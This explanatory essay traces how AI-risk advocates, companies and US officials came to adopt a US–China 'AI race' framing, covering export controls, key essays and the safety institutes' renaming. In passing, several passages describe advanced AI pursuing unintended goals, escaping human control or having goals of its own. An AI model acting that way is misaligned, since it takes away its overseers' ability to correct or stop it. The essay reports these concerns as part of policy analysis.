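# How people concerned with AI risk came to frame AI as a US–China race

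## What the race framing claims

People who describe an "AI race" between the United States and China say that the two countries are competing to build the most powerful AI first, and that the United States must win, or at least stay ahead. American politicians of both parties and the heads of several AI companies talk this way. So do some people who have spent years worrying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and who used to warn that racing would make one more likely.

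People concerned with AI risk worry mostly about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A few researchers think it already exists. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Loss of control means such a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it.

### Four claims that travel together

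Talk of a race usually bundles four claims:

- AI matters to national security.
- China is the main rival.
- The United States should stay ahead of China in AI.
- The United States should speed up.

Each can sound as if it follows from the one above it, but a person can stop at any point on the list.

Handing AI risks to national security bodies is a security framing, but it doesn't depend on the idea of a race. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, now concentrates on harms with a clear perpetrator. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) lists them as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone can think all of these harms are urgent and have no view about China.

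Seeing China as the rival doesn't commit anyone to racing it either. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat the United States and China as the two leading countries in AI and take seriously the idea that superintelligence could let one of them dominate. They still conclude that Washington should work on safety, alone and with others, and "avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose".

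Wanting a country to lead in AI is also different from wanting it to develop AI faster, though this is the pair people confuse most often. In February 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Holding back here means export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Amodei expected to need some acceleration as well, but saw a drawback, since going faster leaves less time to be careful. Export controls widen the lead without reducing that time.

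By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out proposed principles for legislation, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was delaying training. Yet in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that the task is largely to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The two positions do not contradict each other, but they may not fit together in practice.

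The Trump administration holds all four claims. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes dominance its primary goal and calls for cutting red tape. Senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone furthest, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, think an American lead is worth having but deny that it justifies exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

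The goal of "staying ahead" of China has a mild and a strong version. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish keeping a general technological advantage over China, which they took to be the dominant view in American politics at the time, from racing to build superintelligence first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the strong version in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes a policy between the two, which promotes American AI firms while slowing China down.

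### Why second place looks intolerable

The strong version of the race framing holds that AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This would make AI different from other important technologies, where countries often come second and survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in 2014, set the threshold at complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this is a higher threshold than being able to threaten destruction. Several states already have that ability without ruling the world.

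*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. At some point AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Progress then compounds, so whoever crosses that threshold first pulls further ahead each month, and a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader also uses these systems for weapons research. Eventually it can disable every rival's defences with few resources and little risk to itself, and can stop anyone else from building a competing AI.

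Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the race framing in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of a longer work called *Situational Awareness*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's dug-in army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and in a very fast takeoff a lead of months might be enough. Today, a country that lags in stealth aircraft can make up for it with other weapons, and its nuclear weapons will still deter an invader. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence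 would remove both protections, because the leading country would be ahead in every other technology too and could find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends. A government that believes this will feel it has to build superintelligence first, even if it thinks doing so is dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman point to two conditions that must hold for the argument to work. The jump in military power must come very quickly, since with gradual gains other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues address deterrence by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson address speed, arguing that AI knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. For example, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in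 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted decades, because those depend on factories and know-how that can't be copied from a paper. The leak argument is therefore stronger against a lead in algorithms than against a lead in chips.

The race framing also assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption divides believers in dominance from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy.

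### The security dilemma

Suppose the United States builds a huge AI project purely to avoid being dominated by China. Chinese planners can't tell the motive from looking at the data centres, so they build their own project in case the American one is meant for use against them. American planners then take this as confirmation of their fears. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma: steps that one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another, and both can end up less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

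Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise, so rivals seem likely to have trouble judging each other's strength. Advocates' public statements make matters worse. Katzke and Futerman remark that statements such as Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" give Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry. If a rival's project would end a state's ability to deter an attack, striking the rival's data centres before the project is finished starts to look rational. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a policy on that logic in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the threat of sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres, to deter bids for dominance, and they pair it with keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and with economic and military competition.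 Rendall and colleagues don't rule war out, but they doubt that either superpower would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and they add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

How bad the dilemma is depends on what each side wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such a trap, racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both race even though both would have preferred that neither did. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Each side prefers mutual restraint, because even the winner of a race might lose control of its system or stumble into war on the way, and each races only if it expects the other to. The two sides can escape a trust dilemma if each can check that the other is holding back. But a side that is confident the winner would keep control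 may well prefer winning to mutual restraint, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely the winner is to keep control.

Arbel and Tokson add that using the word "race" can help start one, because the other side sees each investment a government justifies by citing the race as evidence that the race is real.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

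Many languages use one word for both safety and security, while English has two. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent. AI safety is about avoiding unintended harm, and AI security is about withstanding deliberate attack. They compare the two to sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals whether noise garbled the message. It doesn't stop a forger, who can change the text and compute a new checksum, so the sender also needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack.

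People don't always use the terms as defined. Lin and colleagues observe that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The distinction still matters, because a body that looks only for attackers may miss a system that fails without one. The Center for AI Policy compares this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

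Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In CSET's translation of a Chinese draft standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translator notes that the standard's original English title used "security", while the translation mostly uses "safety". The word also covers politics. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Chinese standards issued in March 2025 require developers to test models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar anywhere, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. A Chinese company that promises *anquan* may therefore mean something close to what a Western safety researcher means by "safety", obedience to the censors, or both.

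Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences in a study from January 2026. Their corpus consists of official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, among them the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They do not state how many documents it holds. Software moved a window of 15 words or set phrases along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms:

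NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Linking the associated terms produced a network for each jurisdiction.

| Texts | Anchor word | Closest terms (score) |
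|---|---|---|
| EU | safety | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| US | safety | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
| China | *anquan* | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

*Anquan* was also the best-connected term in the Chinese network, while "risk" was the best-connected in the American one. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name: a product that must not injure people, a system that must work reliably, and a service that must not disturb social order.

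The pattern is plausible, but the numbers don't fully support it. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, and President Trump rescinded one of those texts, Biden's order, in January 2025. The Chinese score for stability is modest and barely above the one for evaluation, too thin a margin to support the paper's statement that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with keeping social order. Because *anquan* also means security, comparing it with the English word "safety" alone creates some of the difference. The study is better evidence that officials can agree on a word without agreeing on its content than of what each government does.

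### The safety-minded and their funders

"Safety-minded" here describes people whose stated concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. Lin and colleagues trace the field of AI safety to the mid-2000s, when a few writers began to ask how a future AGI could stay beneficial and controllable. Amodei co-wrote one of the field's founding technical papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents and treated malicious attack as a related but separate subject.

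Many of these people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort. Part of the movement came to rank catastrophic AI risk among the world's most important problems. Axios (2024) noted Aschenbrenner's roots in the movement in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. The largest funder close to the movement is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It funds a large share of AI safety research, as well as work on global health and farm animals. It is also a major funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019 and whose research includes China's AI.

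### Four ways to explain the change

If a safety-minded person once warned against a race and now argues for an American lead, there are several things that might have happened.

People concerned with AI risk may have changed strategy because new facts or better arguments persuaded them that a US lead lowers the risk of catastrophe. On this explanation, they still aim to reduce that risk but have changed their minds about how to do it. We would then expect them to give their reasons, and to change strategy again if the facts changed.

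Alternatively, people concerned with AI risk may have changed only their vocabulary. Officials who won't listen to a talk about losing control of AI may listen to one about cyberattacks or China, so someone who wants the same tests and research money as before may describe them in those terms. Where the change was tactical, the work itself should look much as it did before.

Capture happens when a person or organisation comes to serve or share an institution's priorities because of incentives and surroundings rather than evidence. Nobody has to lie or take a bribe. For example, a researcher might join a defence think tank where every colleague treats China as the problem and papers on China win the grants and meetings. After three years, the researcher may sincerely believe that China is the problem and be able to defend the belief well.

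The remaining possibility is selection, in which nobody changes their mind. The think tank had five applicants and hired the one who already saw China as the main danger. Selection and capture look the same from outside because either way the staff hold the institution's view. Distinguishing them requires a record of what the staff thought before they joined.

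## How people worried about AI risk took up the framing, 2017 to 2025

### Warnings against a race, 2017 and 2018

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles for their field. The "Race Avoidance" principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. It doesn't mention countries. A separate principle is to avoid an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

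In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The quotation comes from Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review, which gives the year but not the occasion. Triolo sees Amodei's later support for an American lead as a reversal, but someone can believe a race could cause safety catastrophes and still want their own country to lead if one happens anyway.

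On 1 November 2017 Amodei was already speaking to a defence audience about AI safety and cybersecurity, at a summit held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The programme, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), also lists Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. CNAS introduced the summit by calling for the United States to find ways to "stay ahead of competitors". Three months later Clark discussed AI and national security with Helen Toner, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence's Transformative Effects on Society* (2018). This order of events would fit both the capture explanation and the possibility that they went to Washington because they thought a warning might do some good there.

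Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, gave the worry its fullest early treatment in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it breeds insecurity and crowds out careful discussion of how to govern AI. An actual race adds pressure to skimp on safety and raises the risk of conflict, whoever wins. If somebody wins, power may become concentrated in their hands. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their paper, argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. It also concludes that, in practice, a race had already taken hold.

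OpenAI expressed the same fear in its charter of April 2018, that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and later its chief executive, apparently invoked a race with China in private while the public consensus was against racing. According to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

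### The chip chokepoint, 2019 to 2021

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published a 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He had also run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. This background doesn't show what he thought about racing China before he took the job.

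Researchers at CSET looked for the part of AI that a government could control. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* reduces competition in AI to data, algorithms and computing power, while noting that the rhetoric about an arms race "often outpaces the technological reality". Algorithms spread through published papers, and data is easy to copy. Advanced chips are easier to control because companies in the United States and a few friendly countries dominate the supply chain.

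Two papers followed from that thought in April 2020. Saif Khan and a co-author explained for CSET what AI chips are and why they matter. Khan and Carrick Flynn, another CSET researcher, wrote *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* for the Brookings Institution. Its title already names China as the country to constrain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could steer AI through chips, cites both papers.

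Meanwhile, Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report of about 750 pages, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt had already given a keynote at the 2017 CNAS summit.

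The first Trump administration supplied the legal tool, according to The Wire China, a news outlet that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. In 2019 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms giant, without a licence. Many companies argued that their goods weren't American exports because the goods shipped from other countries. In 2020 the department turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington forbid a sale between two other countries if American technology was used to make the goods. A Taiwanese factory could no longer sell such chips to Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States.

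Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that "we realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," and that the Trump administration had shown the government could use it. The policy therefore had at least two sources. Safety-minded funders and researchers helped develop the idea, but trade officials with no known interest in AI catastrophe had already created the means to carry it out.

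### The October 2022 export controls

When Joe Biden took office in 2021, several of these people joined the White House's National Security Council or Office of Science and Technology Policy.

| Person | Before 2021 | From 2021 | Does the record show a change of view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Existential risk research at Oxford; IARPA; head of CSET; the national security commission | White House; head of RAND, a think tank, from July 2022 | Too little to tell |
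| Saif Khan | CSET; both chip papers of April 2020 | White House | Same position since 2020; too little to tell before that |
| Carrick Flynn | CSET; co-wrote the paper on China's dependence | Ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the primary | Too little to tell |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET; co-wrote reports on chip controls | National Security Council; Anthropic by September 2025 | No: same position since CSET |
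| Ben Buchanan | CSET; co-wrote reports on chip controls | White House | No: same position since CSET |
| Chris McGuire | Led research at the national security commission | White House | No: same position since the commission |

Work began during the presidential transition, according to The Wire China, when the incoming team was told to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. The team later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the controls, who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree to them. Biden asked for narrow measures on chips, telling his team to "use a scalpel", but told them to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more generally.

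By early 2022 Biden had approved the controls. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, were slow to agree to join. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. A former official says these events were not the reason for the controls, but made the need for speed clearer. That month the government told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best AI chips to China. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced that the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as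 possible".

The full rules came out on 7 October. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides them into four layers:

- China could not buy the most powerful AI chips.
- Chinese designers of such chips could not have them made abroad, because nearly every chip factory relies on American equipment.
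- Chinese factories could not buy the American equipment needed to make advanced chips.
- Chinese toolmakers could not buy the American components needed to build that equipment.

The chip rule restricted a chip only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition singled out chips designed to work together by the thousand in data centres, where companies train large AI models. Chips for games consoles stayed legal. Sellers could still apply for a licence for restricted chips, but officials told them to expect a refusal.

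The rules also went further than the title of the 2020 Brookings paper suggests. China can't depend on a seller for chips it isn't allowed to buy, so the aim had shifted from keeping China as a customer to denying it the best chips.

The CSIS analysis gives a military reason, unrelated to loss of control of AI, for applying the ban to all of China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Because Beijing had a policy of merging civilian and military technology, Washington decided it could keep chips from the military only by denying them to everyone in China.

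Chhabra later gave a slightly different account. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview from September 2025, he recalled that the development of language models, and views about where it was heading, had been "a big focus" of the 2022 controls. But he said the easiest thing for people to understand was that the chips went into computers that model nuclear explosions or help to design weapons, which was true, but not at a scale that the controls would really affect. So the officials seem to have led with the argument that was easiest to explain, a small instance of tactical language. Chhabra's memory may have been coloured by his job at an AI company and by the three years since the controls, in which language models had become far more important. The worry he describes is about China having powerful AI, not about AI that nobody can control.

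Transformer's article attributes Biden's policy of containment partly to concern about AGI, but its chronology only partly supports this. The article dates the serious spread of that concern among senior officials to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Washington policy circles then took up the ideas that AGI was close and that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025 two Axios journalists reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". Fear of AGI may have helped start the controls, but it probably did more to expand them.

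Triolo gives a broader explanation, tracing the controls to two ideas. The first, "compute governance", holds that governments can limit dangerous AI by limiting access to the computing power it needs. It began among people working on AI alignment, and Triolo credits a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Clark co-wrote, with drawing attention to computing power. The second is that the United States should exploit rivals' dependence on technologies they can get only from it or its allies. Triolo claims in The Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022 concern about anyone misusing advanced AI, including terrorists, "morphed into a focus on China". He thinks this was a mistake because it turned a policy for keeping dangerous tools from terrorists into one for holding back a country full of civilian AI companies.

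The dates don't fit the claim very well, since Khan and Flynn were writing about China in April 2020, before the supposed narrowing began. CSET, at least, seems to have been concerned with China from early on. The wider field could still have narrowed, with researchers who once studied misuse in general adopting CSET's view. But Triolo doesn't trace that change in any of them, and Amodei, the one person whose earlier and later statements he compares, was already talking about China in 2017.

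### The case for a lead goes public, 2024

Until 2024, people worried about AI risk who wanted to limit China mostly made their case in policy papers and inside government. That year, several of them presented it to a general audience.

In August, Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that AI companies' public statements had shifted over the previous two years from the benefits of AI for all humanity towards a contest between nations. Her main example was Altman, who had been a leading proponent of the earlier message. He now warned in the Washington Post that if China took the lead, it would force foreign companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. Werner thinks the new framing appealed partly because talk of China is nearly the only thing that gets both American parties to spend money. If the New Yorker's account of 2017 is right, Altman was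 mostly saying in public in 2024 what he had already been telling officials.

*Situational Awareness* appeared in June. Besides making the military argument, Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power plants so that the US would stay ahead. "The free world's very survival is at stake," he wrote. He wanted the US to keep its lead by speeding up its own AI development, whereas the chip papers had relied on holding China back.

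There is little evidence that Aschenbrenner was a convert, although he came out of effective altruism and OpenAI, and too little to tell whether he ever opposed a race with China. His 2020 economics paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, argues that faster growth can reduce the long-run risk of extinction because richer societies spend more on safety. The paper isn't about China, but he evidently didn't regard speed as the main danger. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and which Transformer put at more than $1.5 billion. Because he launched the fund after the essay, it can't easily explain why he wrote it, though it does give him a reason to go on believing it.

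Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, science and prosperity, but one passage sets out what he calls an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the strategy, which he calls the carrot. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

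Amodei introduced all this as "my current guess at the best way", but it differs greatly from the warning of 2017. The passage still acknowledges the risk of racing, though its recommended response now includes scaling quickly and slowing China down. In a footnote, Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, the think tank that Matheny had by then led for two years. Ideas clearly passed between these institutions, but the footnote doesn't make clear whether the draft persuaded Amodei or gave him words for something he already thought.

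In November, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The timing suggests influence but doesn't establish it. The commission dealt with China rather than AI risk, so it had no earlier consensus against racing to abandon.

### "Just the first time I'm talking about it", 2025

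In January 2025 DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, alarmed American investors. Amodei responded with an essay arguing that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, he thought controls were needed to keep China from taking a "commanding lead on the global stage".

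A few days later, in a *ChinaTalk* interview on 5 February, Schneider (2025) reminded Amodei that the AI safety community, Amodei included, had warned about racing for years, and asked how he had arrived at his present view. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that a neck-and-neck race still worried him. He said he had felt for a long time that keeping the United States ahead of China was very important, adding, "This is just the first time I'm talking about it."

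Taken literally, the last part of that remark is wrong, because the entente passage had been public for four months. In July 2023, Amodei had already recommended in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that the AI supply chain be secured so that the United States could maintain its lead. The testimony makes the rest of the remark more believable, since it shows that the view was at least a year and a half old by February 2025. There is less evidence from before 2023. Werner says the early writings of both Amodei and Altman show a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all and that the main threat is an adversary winning, but quotes none of those writings.

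So Amodei's public position changed from warning about a US–China race to arguing for leading one. His private view may have changed too, or he may have kept it to himself earlier. There is too little evidence to tell which. His own account supports the second possibility, but anyone would prefer to give that account, because it involves neither a reversal nor an employer's interests. In its favour, Amodei did not disown the old warning when Schneider offered him the chance. He said a lead would make racing less dangerous because it would leave time to work on safety.

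He was less hopeful about the alternative. He said two rival states live in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no common law to bind them as American law binds American companies. He thought the United States should still try to cooperate with China, and would welcome even a treaty that made things 10% safer. But he thought the arguments for catastrophe were "not anywhere near strong enough" to make two superpowers stop, and he told those who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce better evidence.

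That March, Anthropic told the White House science office that the United States needed both a robust way to evaluate the national security implications of AI systems and strict limits on chip exports. In May, Clark told a Washington forum that people had overhyped DeepSeek, but that with unlimited computing power it "might become a closer competitor". Clark had moved in the same circles as Amodei since 2017, but without a statement from those years about who should lead, it is unclear whether his view changed.

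By September Chhabra was running national security policy at Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that the United States should seek a large lead because China is planning military operations against it, Chinese technology companies can't refuse to help China's army, and AI could transform what an army can do within about three years. "We shouldn't try to make this a close race," he said. He also defended Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, arguing that Western governments didn't try to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind in technology during the Cold War. That more relaxed policy came later, when the United States had no great enemy left, and Chhabra thinks it is no longer appropriate.

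Chhabra supports nearly the same policy as Amodei but argues for it differently. Amodei wants the lead partly to gain time for safety, whereas most of Chhabra's case does not depend on worries about losing control of AI. Chhabra also held his view at a think tank and in the White House before he brought it to an AI company. He is therefore a poor example of a safety-minded person who came to this view through government.

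### *When the Chips Are Down*

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject eight years after his paper with Cave, in *When the Chips Are Down*, a working paper dated 28 April 2026 that he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It examines how technology companies and their backers came to act as power brokers in the supposed race. Lu explained much of it for general readers in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

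Lu presents her study as a comparison between what companies, investors, think tanks and officials said about China from 2017 onwards and what each of them was seeking at the time. She takes their statements from newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, essays and submissions to government, and uses government contracts, political donations and previous jobs as evidence of what they were seeking. She also interviews specialists on China to test the premise that Beijing is in the same race.

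Much of what she finds has nothing to do with AI safety. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Also in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

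Lu also describes two coalitions that share the race framing but disagree about what to do. The coalition that shaped Biden's policy included Schmidt, CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Its members tended to think AGI was near, so they wanted to deny China the chips to build it. The coalition around Trump includes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who was the president's AI adviser, and several people from Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the circle of the investor Peter Thiel. Many of them doubt AGI is close. For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology, and he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than have China learn to make its own.

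Zuckerberg, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz had no record of warning against an AI race, so they had no change of heart to explain. The puzzle is only why the members of the first coalition who started out concerned about safety took up the race framing.

The evidence shows clearly who used the framing and what they stood to gain. It shows their motives less clearly, because people who profit from an argument may also believe it, and Lu accepts that some advocates are sincere. It is also hard to show from documents that lobbying caused a policy, since officials might have adopted it anyway. The Trump administration's measures against Huawei, for example, came before most of the essays and lobbying about AGI.

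Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lu have commitments of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh was warning about race rhetoric in 2018 and now calls the race to a decisive advantage "a dangerous fiction", so he at least has been consistent. Lu's article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET under its old name, as the article discloses. Any bias from this funding would run against Lu's conclusion, since she is criticising a policy that the funder helped to bring about.

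## How the safety institutes were renamed, and what changed in their work

In 2025 two government bodies that test advanced AI dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The two governments gave quite different reasons, so it would be too simple to treat the changes as a single event in which both gave up on safety to join the race with China.

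### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it changed the name to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

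Under its new name, AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the risks of the most advanced models. The government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department already dealt with those subjects elsewhere, and that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

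Officials gave inconsistent accounts of how much was changing. Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Yet the same release made national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that national security would "continue to be a driving principle". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, says the renaming broadened the institute's mandate, but wrongly dates the change to January 2025, so its account may be unreliable. Most likely Kyle publicly limited the institute to work it was mostly doing already, and added a crime team.

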